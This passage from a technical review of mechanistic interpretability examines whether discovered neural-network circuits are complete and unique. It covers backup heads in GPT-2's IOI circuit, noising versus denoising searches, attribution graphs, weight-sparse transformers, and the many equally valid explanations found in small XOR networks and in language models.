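Removing the whole circuit also removes $U$, which $B_2$ needs, so the network fails and the test doesn't reveal $B_2$. IOI has roughly this structure, with the S-inhibition heads as $U$, the name movers as $B_1$ and their backups as $B_2$.

The same problem affects a search for backups in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for the circuits behind the concept of being alive. After removing each model's circuit, the researchers ran the same discovery method (EAP-IG) on what remained. The new circuits had faithfulness near zero in all four models. The researchers conclude that the original circuit isn't just one of many equally good alternatives, but grant that a backup might be too spread out for the method to find. Their result is good evidence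 against a second, fully separate circuit, but much weaker evidence against a backup for one stage, because removing the original circuit would cut off that backup's inputs and stop it from working.

A poor circuit can also pass the removal test, because disrupting a computation is easier than reproducing it. *Query Circuits* (2025) compares several methods of finding circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for individual exam questions. The circuits differed in how well they reproduced the model's behaviour, but the rest of the network did badly without them whichever method was used, so the removal test didn't separate the good circuits from the poor ones.

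Replacing the outputs of the IOI circuit's 26 heads did more damage than replacing those of all 144 heads in the network, because the remaining heads pushed the network towards the wrong name. This extra damage looks like a success by the removal test, but it appears as a gap in the incompleteness score. When $K$ is the entire circuit, the network with those heads replaced differs from an empty circuit by about 1.07.

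Researchers sometimes use "complete" in another sense, to mean that the circuit is enough to perform the task by itself. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. When the examples had symbols as labels, the intact model favoured the right label by a margin of 0.55. A circuit of 79 heads reached about 0.27 by itself, and one of 189 heads reached 0.89. The paper calls the larger circuit complete within the layers it covers. By Wang's definition, however, the larger circuit is slightly further from the model on these prompts, with a gap of 0.34 compared with 0.28 for the smaller one. It probably leaves out heads that reduce the model's preference for the right label.

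### Gates that each kind of patching misses

Chen and colleagues trace most incompleteness to OR gates, and they explain which connections a search will miss by sorting them into three kinds of gate. In each, several senders feed one receiver:

- AND: the receiver affects the output only if every sender is active.
- OR: the receiver has its full effect if at least one sender is active.
- ADDER: each sender adds its own share to the receiver's effect.

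As in the earlier toy cases, noising misses OR gates and denoising misses AND gates. Both find ADDER gates, because each sender has its own effect. Most circuit searches use noising. ACDC and mask training still tend to keep one connection of each OR gate, but EAP can miss the whole gate.

Chen and colleagues argue that, to be as faithful as possible, a circuit needs every AND and ADDER connection, but only one connection from each OR gate. To do as well as possible on the removal test, it needs every OR and ADDER connection, but only one from each AND gate. Even a perfect search for a small, faithful circuit will therefore leave out OR connections.

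To fix this, they search by both noising and denoising and combine the results. For ACDC and EAP, they add the two effects of each connection, and for mask training they learn two masks and average them. This at most doubles the computation. Comparing the two searches also shows each connection's type. Connections that appear only in the noising search are AND, those that appear only in the denoising search are OR, and those that appear in both are ADDER.

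To check the labels, they ablated pairs of connections in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The table shows how much the receiver still affected the output, as a KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ.

| Gate | Both connections kept | One ablated | Both ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.50 | 0.02 or 0.04 | 0.00 |
| OR | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| ADDER | 0.65 | 0.32 or 0.36 | 0.00 |

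The pattern is very clear, though it partly follows from how the connections were sorted. The removal test is better evidence of whether the method works. The next table shows GPT-2 small's accuracy on IOI after a circuit of 5,000 connections was removed. Lower accuracy is better.

| Search algorithm | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| EAP | 29% | 13% | 9% |
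| Edge Pruning (mask training) | 21% | 11% | 11% |

EAP gains the most, as the theory predicts. Denoising alone produces most of the improvement, which also fits the theory, because the removal test doesn't need complete AND gates. But denoising alone gives much less faithful circuits, which is the reason to use both directions. The combined circuits also did better when Chen and colleagues ran a test like Wang's on thirty sampled subsets. Their average incompleteness was 0.3, compared with 1.2 to 1.6 for the three standard methods. This result deserves more weight because it doesn't depend on removing everything at once.

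The combined search is also more repeatable. If an algorithm keeps only one connection from an OR gate, the choice of connection may depend on chance. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits disagreed. For IOI circuits of 1,000 connections, noising alone produced more disagreements than the combined search, by about 90 with Edge Pruning, 22 with ACDC and 5 with EAP. The two searches produced circuits that were about equally faithful. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) concede that this makes it hard to show directly that the combined search finds better circuits.

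The gates in the IOI circuit make sense. AND gates mostly join heads with different functions, as when a name mover needs both S-inhibition and induction heads. OR gates mostly join heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. But how common each gate is depends on the search algorithm. ACDC found AND, OR and ADDER gates in nearly equal numbers, while Edge Pruning found mostly ADDER gates, so we can't tell from these counts how much redundancy the network has.

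Three kinds of gate can't describe every circuit. Suppose a receiver is active when exactly one of its two senders is active (XOR). It is inactive in both the clean and the corrupted run, and changing either sender in either run switches it on. Both searches would find both connections, and the method would label them ADDER. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't handle XOR. The method does worse on a receiver that needs any two of its three senders, because scoring one connection at a time finds none of the connections in either direction.

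### Causes that don't change the output

The gate analysis assumes that each receiver connects directly to the output. Further back in a network, a component can matter to another component in the circuit without having any overall effect on the answer. Mueller explains this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker sees it and ducks, and the hiker survives. The hiker wouldn't have ducked without the boulder, and wouldn't have survived without ducking. Yet the boulder didn't save the hiker's life, because with no boulder the hiker would have been fine. Let $b$ be 1 if the boulder falls and $d$ be 1 if the hiker ducks:

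$$\text{survival} = 1 - b\,(1 - d), \qquad d = b$$

Survival is 1 whether $b$ is 0 or 1. It drops to 0 only if the boulder falls and we stop the hiker from ducking. Dependence is therefore not transitive, because survival depends on ducking and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival does not depend on the boulder.

A search that keeps only what changes the output will find the ducking and leave out the boulder, so the circuit won't explain why the hiker ducked. Wang's test would detect this particular omission. If we remove the ducking from both the circuit and the full model, the hiker survives in the circuit, which has no boulder, but dies in the full model.

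Mueller cites a condition from Halpern under which, if component C depends on B and B depends on A, C also depends on A. B must lie on every path from A to C, and A must be able to bring about every value that B can take. Mueller expects this to be rare for neurons, heads and learned features, because information can take many paths around any one of them. The whole residual stream after a layer lies on every path from earlier layers to later ones, but it is too coarse to interpret.

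This gap appeared in one of the circuits that Samuel Marks and others published in 2024. The circuits were made of features from sparse autoencoders, which are small networks trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. The circuit with the gap explained how Pythia-70M continues a numbered list with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. It combined a mechanism that copies patterns from earlier in the text with a more general one that produces the next item in a sequence. But the circuit showed no inputs to the second mechanism's key feature, which was in the attention of layer 3.

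Mueller reran the method with the activation of that feature as the output measure, instead of the logit difference, and found the missing steps. Features in layer 0 detect particular numbers, features in layer 1 detect runs of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 detect increasing runs. A parallel chain of features detects commas, then commas in lists of numbers. The new circuit also showed that the original feature responds mainly to sequences of numbers, rather than to sequences in general as first described.

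Including everything that affects any part of the circuit quickly makes it too large to read. Mueller's search also picked up features for citations, which may reflect the texts used more than how the model counts. Mueller recommends keeping some of these local causes and using more varied data to weed out the incidental ones. Someone who wants to predict how the model will behave on new inputs probably needs some of these causes, but someone who only wants to prune or edit it can leave them out.

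### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) takes a different approach to the missing steps. It builds a more readable copy of the network and traces every step in the copy, instead of searching the original. The copy uses a cross-layer transcoder, a set of sparse features trained to imitate the network's MLP blocks together. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing the MLP blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts in a test set that excluded the easiest ones.

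To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues removed the remaining mismatch with the original model by fixing the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values and adding error nodes. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains, these nodes supply whatever the transcoder fails to capture at each position and layer. The result matches the original model exactly on that prompt, but this is not evidence that the features explain anything, because the error nodes would guarantee a match for any transcoder, however bad.

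The attribution graph shows how the tokens, features and error nodes of this copy influence one another and the output. To measure influence, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each connection and scale the inputs of every node so that they sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting table of connections, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

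Two scores summarize how much of the graph consists of features rather than errors. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines both for a subset of features that a researcher has selected. The completeness score is the share of inputs to the graph's nodes that comes from the selected features, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes through the selected features.

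The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score. Suppose every node gets 80% of its input from explained sources and 20% from errors. Completeness is 0.8 at any path length, but a two-step path keeps only 0.8² = 0.64 of the tokens' influence, and a four-step path keeps 0.41. On an example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. Path length probably accounts for most of the difference in replacement scores. On another prompt, paths averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. Combining these lengths with the completeness scores gives $0.80^{2.3}$ and $0.78^{3.7}$, or about 0.60 and 0.40, which are close to the measured replacement scores.

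These graphs are still too large to read, so researchers prune them. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph pruned to 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and one pruned to 55 nodes, the default setting, had a completeness of 0.70. Others have since trained similar transcoders. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open library, reports a completeness of about 0.95 and a replacement score of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B.

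A high score is easy to get if the graph doesn't have to be simple. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds attribution graphs from a model's own neurons and finds that the full set gets a perfect replacement score of 1.0, because the original MLP blocks leave no errors. That score explains nothing, so a score means little without the number of active features. With 10 to 100 active features, one family of transcoders beat a reduced set of neurons and another did not.

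The "completeness" score here measures how much of one computation the features account for on one prompt. It also has little to do with Wang's completeness. It involves no ablation, so a backup that is inactive on that prompt doesn't lower it. Nor does it cover how attention patterns form, because an attribution graph takes them as given. The graph can show what a head copied but not why the head attended to that position. In the IOI task, a graph could omit how the S-inhibition heads redirect the name movers' attention, which is central to the mechanism, without lowering its score.

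The replacement model may also work differently from the original. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of prompting a model for the country Copenhagen is in. With one transcoder per layer, the graph shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers. A cross-layer transcoder merges the repeated steps, so its graph doesn't show this exchange even if the original model does it. Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs by ablating features in the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, so the graphs are a good source of hypotheses, but each hypothesis needs its own experiment.

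Error nodes are also a problem for the older circuits made of sparse features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that the circuits researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21, where 1 would match the model. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the readable part of those circuits depended on a part that nobody had interpreted.

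### Training a network that is easier to take apart

Another option is to train a network with fewer connections, which leaves fewer places where a circuit could miss part of the computation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set most of the weights to zero, keeping only the largest in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

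They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that did the task well enough, and froze everything else at its average value over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well.

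The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP block has one neuron that is active on either kind of opening mark, and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit's main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. With so few connections, a researcher could conceivably check the unused ones one by one.

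Gao and colleagues found that each circuit kept its performance on the task when run alone, and that the network did badly without it. As the example with $U$, $B_1$ and $B_2$ shows, a circuit can pass both tests and still omit a backup. Their models still had redundant parts. For a task about closing nested lists, the researchers removed a few of these by hand and scaled up others to compensate. They think this was harmless, but warn that combining parts can hide other functions.

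The best evidence here that the circuit is complete comes from testing its predictions on the whole network. In the nested-list circuit, one head averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, and a later head triggers a double closing bracket when the average is high enough. If the model works this way, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket, and a stray open bracket in an earlier comment should make it close a flat list with two. Both errors occurred, the first of them in the unpruned model. A backup mechanism outside the circuit that counted brackets correctly would have prevented them. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

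*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this idea and finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be interpreted individually, a far larger share than in dense models. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the most capable systems.

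The researchers therefore tried using a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two models' activations to correspond, with a learned translation between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The dense model evidently responds to such a signal, but the experiment can't rule out that other parts of the model do the same job.

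## Counting the valid explanations of a small network

Showing that no other circuit would do as well requires checking every alternative, which is possible only in a very small network. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained such networks on logical functions, including XOR, which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They listed every candidate explanation and counted how many passed the field's tests. If only one passes, the explanation is identifiable. The term comes from statistics, where parameters are identifiable if the data and the model's assumptions allow only one set of values.

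Méloux and colleagues distinguish two ways to explain a network's behaviour, neither of which led them to a single answer. In the first, a researcher finds a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then works out what its parts do, as Wang and colleagues did for IOI. In the second, the researcher starts with an algorithm that could solve the task and searches for where the network implements it, as in distributed alignment search (DAS).

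### Several readings of one circuit

In the XOR network, 85 circuits reproduced the behaviour with zero error. The researchers then interpreted each circuit as a set of logic gates. Each interpretation, or mapping, sorts every neuron's activations into 0s and 1s and assigns the neuron a gate, such as AND or OR. A mapping is consistent if, on every input, each neuron's 0 or 1 is what its gate would output given the 0s and 1s of the neurons that feed it. The circuits had 45,543 consistent mappings in all, an average of 535.8 each.

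A circuit with two hidden neurons shows how several readings can fit:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2 - 1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

| Inputs | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If any value above ½ counts as a 1, then $h_1$ is an OR gate, $h_2$ is an AND gate, and the output is 1 when $h_1$ is 1 and $h_2$ is 0. But one could equally call the output neuron an XOR gate, which is 1 when $h_1$ and $h_2$ differ. The two readings give different outputs only when $h_1$ is 0 and $h_2$ is 1, and no input produces that combination.

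Labels can also be reversed. If low values of $h_2$ count as 1, the neuron becomes a NAND gate ("not both") and the output becomes a plain AND. The two hidden neurons can each be labelled either way, which gives four labellings. Each labelling leaves two possible gates for the output, so this circuit has eight consistent readings.

Some of these explanations differ only in whether they call a neuron AND or NAND, and counting them separately overstates the disagreement. The choice between the two output gates matters because they give different outputs when $h_1$ is forced to 0 and $h_2$ to 1. In that case the formula gives $y = -2$, which counts as 0, so the XOR reading is wrong. The consistency test can't reveal this because it covers only ordinary runs.

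### Swapping values between two runs

The second route does test predictions about interventions. In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces the values of chosen neurons with the values they take on another input, the source. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the proposed algorithm and compares its output with the network's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the outputs match, and Geiger and colleagues use it to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network.

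Suppose the algorithm computes $P$ ($x_1$ OR $x_2$) and $Q$ ($x_1$ AND $x_2$), then outputs 1 if $P$ is 1 and $Q$ is 0. Map $P$ to $h_1$ and $Q$ to $h_2$. Take (1, 1) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, and swap only $P$:

1. In the algorithm, $P$ becomes 0 and $Q$ stays at 1, so the output is 0.
2. In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0 and $h_2$ stays at 1, so $y = -2$, which counts as 0.
3. The outputs match, so this swap is a success.

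A rival algorithm that ends by taking the XOR of $P$ and $Q$ would output 1 here, so it fails. When we swap only $P$, the first algorithm matches the network on all 16 pairs of base and source inputs, and the rival matches it on 15, an accuracy of 94%. Many researchers would accept that accuracy, even though the rival is wrong about the last step.

Several algorithms can reach perfect accuracy on the same network. For example, another algorithm computes the answer in a single step, stores it in a variable $V$, and outputs $V$. If we map $V$ to $h_1$ and $h_2$ together, swapping both neurons always gives the source's answer, so the accuracy is again 100%. This account is compatible with the first but coarser, and testing it alone would not show that the two neurons do different jobs.

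Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms on the XOR network but found 159 mappings that were perfectly accurate and minimal, meaning that they used no more of the network than they needed. That is an average of about 80 mappings per algorithm. So a perfect score for one mapping doesn't show that the algorithm is only in that place.

### How the number grows and shrinks

When Méloux and colleagues widened the network's layers from two neurons to five, the median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 for one kind of explanation and from 8 to about 3,700 for another.

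Some of this growth occurs because larger networks have more possible subsets of connections. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers and one output has 10 connections if its hidden layers are two neurons wide, and 40 if they are five wide. The number of subsets rises from about a thousand to about a trillion, so the number of valid circuits can rise steeply even if the share of valid ones falls. Idle parts also inflate the total. In the toy network of Hadad and colleagues, ignoring the idle component would reduce the number of faithful circuits from 16 to 8.

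By contrast, training a network on more tasks reduced the number of valid explanations, possibly because the tasks had to share the same few neurons, which left less spare capacity for duplicates.

*Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up that also uses small networks and Boolean tasks, found the same effect of width. Task complexity was also a strong predictor. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to one causal pathway surrounded by more and more redundant circuits. If that is typical, a large count may often reflect many versions of one mechanism rather than many rival mechanisms, and any version a researcher picked would be roughly right. We can't tell from the count alone whether this is the case.

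The count can also be high for harder tasks and larger networks. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a network that classifies handwritten digits.

Networks that behave identically can also have different circuits. He et al. trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. With a threshold of 0.9 for how well a set of units had to carry the answer, the circuit had two units in 10 networks, three units in 19 and four units in one.

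### Trying to break the ties

Preferring the sparsest circuit works in Hadad's toy network, but other networks may have more than one smallest circuit. *How Far Can Observation Take Us?*, a post in a blog series that repeats the experiment, trained an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. Several sets of neurons gave perfect accuracy, and a given set could work with several choices of connections. Two of these choices had the same number of connections arranged differently, so counting connections gives no reason to prefer either one.

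Preferring small circuits can also favour an incomplete one, as with Wang's two identical sub-circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) drops the minimality requirement because minimal circuits are so hard to find. Without that requirement, rewriting the hidden variables in different coordinates is enough to produce a new, equally faithful circuit.

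Training methods that encourage sparsity don't help much either. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness* penalised large weights, which pushes many weights to zero, and found only a weak correlation with uniqueness.

Training the network for longer would not necessarily remove the ties. A lower loss brings its outputs closer to the right answers, but different parts of the network can still produce the same answers, as they do in Hadad's toy network, which has no error.

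Testing the circuits on noisy and extreme inputs, beyond the four exact ones, did not identify a single best circuit in either of the blog's first two XOR networks. In the first, trained with noisy inputs, all the circuits began to disagree with the network under noise, but the two best remained too close to separate. More extreme inputs, such as (0, 10) in place of (0, 1), didn't separate them either. In the second, trained with almost no noise, the circuits differed more, but one was more robust to noise and another did better on extreme inputs. Some circuits even gave better answers than the full network, but that isn't evidence that they describe it well.

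We could also require an explanation to cover every state of the network, so that each neuron has a role and each activation has a label. This excludes circuits that ignore part of the network, but all eight readings of the two-neuron circuit meet the requirement on ordinary inputs. If we extend it to states that arise only under intervention, the four readings with the wrong output gate fail, and the remaining four differ only in the names of their labels. A stricter requirement can therefore remove real disagreements between readings, at least in a circuit this simple. It is harder to satisfy in practice because the number of combined states grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

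The next two posts in the series tried interventions on the first XOR network. In *Poking and Editing the Circuits*, changing a neuron inside both the circuit and the full network gave a slight advantage to one of the two best circuits. Forcing the neurons to extreme values didn't help distinguish the circuits because nearly every circuit passed, probably because the neurons' response flattens out at extremes and the circuits all end up in the same state. If a circuit is the whole explanation, changing neurons outside it shouldn't matter. These changes had little effect within the normal range of values, but values far outside that range broke every circuit.

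*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* then treated each circuit as one unit and patched either the circuit or everything outside it. Several circuits scored perfectly for being both sufficient and necessary for the answer. The tests that patched the rest of the network singled out one set of neurons, the same set that had been slightly ahead earlier, but the best choices of connections within that set still tied.

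Tests of what lies outside the circuit separated candidates that faithfulness tests could not, as one would expect from the examples of redundancy in larger models. But the researchers still couldn't say which connections mattered, even though the network had only four hidden neurons, they knew the function it computed, and they could list every circuit.

### When any algorithm fits any network

The mappings so far assign an algorithm's variables to parts of a network. DAS allows more freedom by rotating the activations first, so that a variable can be assigned to a direction. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) let the mapping transform the activations in any reversible way, including non-linear ones. They proved that, under fairly mild conditions, every algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with every network that solves it.

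The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation exists that would produce any given output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers suitably ordered, to have room for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input produces different activations, a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input from the activations and look up the value the algorithm's variable would have. When someone replaces that value, the mapping can supply an activation that makes the network give the output the algorithm would give. The mapping then implements the algorithm, and the network only has to keep inputs distinct and produce the required outputs.

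Sutter and colleagues tested whether such mappings can be learned in practice, using reversible neural networks as the non-linear mappings on two tasks. In the first, a small network received two pairs of items and had to output "true" if the items matched in both pairs or in neither, and "false" otherwise. With linear mappings, the algorithm that compares each pair separately was much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones. Earlier researchers had also found this difference, which seems to show where the network does the comparison. With non-linear mappings, the difference disappeared. The most complex mappings also reached over 80% accuracy on untrained networks with random weights.

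The second task was IOI, tested on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm had one inner variable, which recorded whether the third name in the sentence repeats the first or the second. Only the two larger models learned the task, but a non-linear mapping aligned the algorithm with all the models. The alignment's accuracy was 100% for models with random weights.

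These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A random network has no IOI algorithm to discover. Interchange accuracy therefore can't show that a network uses an algorithm unless we also know how flexible the mapping was.

The experiments fell short of the theorem in another respect. One algorithm for the matching task copied the first item and did the rest in one step. Its accuracy stayed at around 50% with every kind of mapping, though the theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists. Further experiments suggested that the learned mapping was too small to reach perfect accuracy. More importantly, the IOI mappings had low accuracy on sentences with names that hadn't appeared in training. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect mapping in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and suggest that the ability to generalise should be crucial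 in judging a mapping. However, their learned mappings did work on new sentences made from familiar names, which the theorem doesn't explain.

### Restricting the mapping

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that the theorem is right but concerns a minimal notion of implementing an algorithm. They compare the theorem to arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who held that on a loose enough definition, physical objects implement computations trivially. They accept that an unrestricted mapping gives real control over the network in principle, since it specifies which change to make to get the result the algorithm predicts. They think it is hard to ask for more than this for one fixed behaviour of one fixed network.

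However, researchers almost always also want to know what a network will do on inputs they haven't tried, or after further training. Suppose a child can say whether two pairs of pictures match in the same way when the pictures are shapes and faces. If the child does this by comparing the pictures in each pair and then comparing the results, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. The explanation is useful because it predicts this. A mapping that doesn't reflect how the system works is unlikely to make such predictions, because nothing ensures that it will assign the right values to new inputs.

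This reply fits the evidence well. The non-linear mappings failed on new names, as Geiger, Harding and Icard would expect. They also cite experiments in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how language models would handle variants of a task, such as prices in an unfamiliar currency. For the matching task, a rotation was enough to reveal the algorithm in a trained network.

But the reply leaves open which mappings to allow. Linear ones are the usual choice, and Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained language model that has been shown to store a causal variable non-linearly. Small recurrent networks do, though, so allowing only linear mappings would miss some genuine mechanisms. Sutter and colleagues found that in the 410-million-parameter model, linear mappings became more accurate during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer non-linear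 mapping was nearly perfect from the start. They are therefore inclined to trust the linear result, but they say they can't justify this intuition formally.

Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) settle a narrower part of the question in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* Suppose each concept in an algorithm corresponds to its own block of coordinates in a network. They show that every such correspondence is sure to survive a re-description that changes coordinates reversibly within each block, then moves them to new positions while keeping track of which block each came from. Any re-description that mixes blocks will break at least one correspondence.

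The example replaces two binary variables, $x_1$ and $x_2$, with $y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2$ and $y_2 = x_2$. This loses no information, since $x_1 = y_1 \oplus y_2$. But the first concept, $x_1$, now depends on both coordinates, so setting it to 0 means copying the current value of $y_2$ into $y_1$ rather than setting one variable to a fixed value.

Someone who already has a correspondence can use the theorem to carry it over to another description of the same network, or to a second network with equivalent blocks, but the theorem doesn't establish which correspondence was right to begin with. Restricting the mapping doesn't solve that problem either, since Méloux and colleagues counted their 159 mappings from a finite list of candidates, without the flexible transformations that Sutter's theorem needs.

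### What carries over to large networks

A single counterexample, even in a small network, is enough to refute the claim that passing a test guarantees a unique explanation. The XOR results therefore show that zero error, consistent readings and perfect interchange accuracy don't establish uniqueness. Anyone who claims that a circuit in a language model is the unique explanation needs a further argument.

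Results from these small networks can't show how many valid explanations a large model has. Language models are far wider but also learn vastly more tasks, and the trends for width and number of tasks point in different directions. A language task is also a stricter test of a circuit. There are only 16 logical functions of two binary inputs, so a circuit that computed one at random would match XOR once in 16 times. With ten binary inputs, there are $2^{1024}$ functions, and a match by luck is practically impossible. A language task has many more possible inputs than that, which should rule out accidental matches but not redundant mechanisms that give the same answers.

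On the other hand, researchers rarely require zero error from a language model's circuit. They accept one that recovers most of the average effect on a sample of prompts, and more candidates meet this looser standard. We can't estimate from the small networks how these influences balance. Yavuz has since studied the question directly in pretrained language models by testing every subset of a small group of neurons.

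## Different circuits for the same task in language models

Three studies from 2026 looked for alternative circuits in language models trained on ordinary text, and all three found some. It is less clear whether these circuits are different mechanisms in the model, because a search can also return different circuits when it is noisy or when the test is too easy to pass.

### Two IOI circuits that barely overlap

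Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, trained masks over the 32,491 connections of GPT-2 small. (They are a different team from the one that sorted connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates.) They set everything outside the mask to zero, so a circuit had to do the IOI task with no leftover activity from the rest of the network. The training objective rewarded right answers, few connections, and poor performance by the rest of the network when the circuit was missing. To find a second circuit, the researchers added a penalty for reusing any connection in the set $R$ that earlier searches had chosen:

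$$\text{penalty} = \frac{\lambda}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

Here $|E|$ is the total number of connections, $\sigma(l_e)$ measures how strongly the mask favours keeping connection $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

| Circuit | Connections | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the network without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,158 | 100% | 46.2% |
| B | 1,289 | 100% | 45.8% |

Accuracy is the share of sentences on which the right name gets a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing scores 50%. A and B share 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appear in at least one of them. On eight other benchmarks covering grammar and Python documentation, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, with accuracies above 91%.

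Across 20 searches with the penalty, the IOI circuits averaged about 930 connections and 99.6% accuracy, but only 11 connections appeared in all of them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the searches don't converge on a common core, and that each result is one of many valid circuits for the task.

Two random sets as large as A and B would share about 46 connections, so A and B share twice as many as chance predicts, despite the penalty for reuse. Twenty random sets of this size would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them, but 11 connections appear in all 20 circuits, even though most of the searches penalized reusing them. This is a sign of agreement. Those 11 connections score over 90% by themselves, so the other 900 or so in each circuit add less than ten percentage points, yet they account for nearly all of the difference between circuits. An overlap percentage does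 not show this because it counts every connection equally. The researchers say in an appendix that the shared connections could be "highly robust or essentially indispensable components".

The overlap also depends on how closely a circuit has to match the model. Chen and colleagues repeated the IOI search with Edge Pruning, another way of training masks, which replaces missing connections with values from corrupted inputs. Circuits that only had to choose the right name averaged 320 connections, 35 of which appeared in every run. Circuits that had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word averaged about 499 connections, 226 of which appeared in every run. They think the stricter objective makes the method look more stable than it is. The result fits at least as well with the opposite reading, that the greater stability is real because fewer circuits can reproduce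 everything the model does on a sentence than can prefer "Mary" to "John".

### The counting argument

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose that keeping connection $e$ adds a fixed list of numbers $s_e$ to the model's outputs, with one number for each output on each prompt. The effect of a circuit $C$ is then a sum:

$$S(C) = \sum_{e \in C} s_e$$

Let $D$ be the length of these lists, and let $B$ be the largest size any entry can have. If we round every entry of $S(C)$ to the nearest multiple of $\delta$, the circuits with $s$ connections can produce only a limited number of different results:

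$$K \le \left( \left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1 \right)^D$$

There are $\binom{|E|}{s}$ circuits with $s$ of the model's $|E|$ edges. If that number is larger than $K$, the number of possible rounded results, at least two circuits round to the same result, so their effects differ by at most $\delta$. A stricter version of the count guarantees a pair with little overlap. Small differences in the outputs don't change the answer if the model scores it far enough above the alternatives.

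The argument assumes that the effects of connections add up. That is reasonable for small changes, but isolating the circuit here removes about 97% of the network, and many components in GPT-2 small interact strongly. Also, two circuits whose outputs round to the same result could both differ from the full model by the same amount. The proof rules out this possibility by assuming that the circuits' outputs stay close to the model's, which is most of what it was meant to show.

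The guarantee holds only if there are more connections than outputs, because $K$'s upper limit is at least $2^D$ and there are fewer than $2^{|E|}$ circuits of any one size. The proof counts one connection per attention head and MLP block, or 156 for GPT-2 small. Even if the model had a single output per prompt, the guarantee would cover fewer than 156 prompts, and the model has about 50,000 outputs on each. The argument makes it plausible that large networks contain many circuits that agree on a small test set, but it can't establish this for IOI.

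### Are A and B separate mechanisms?

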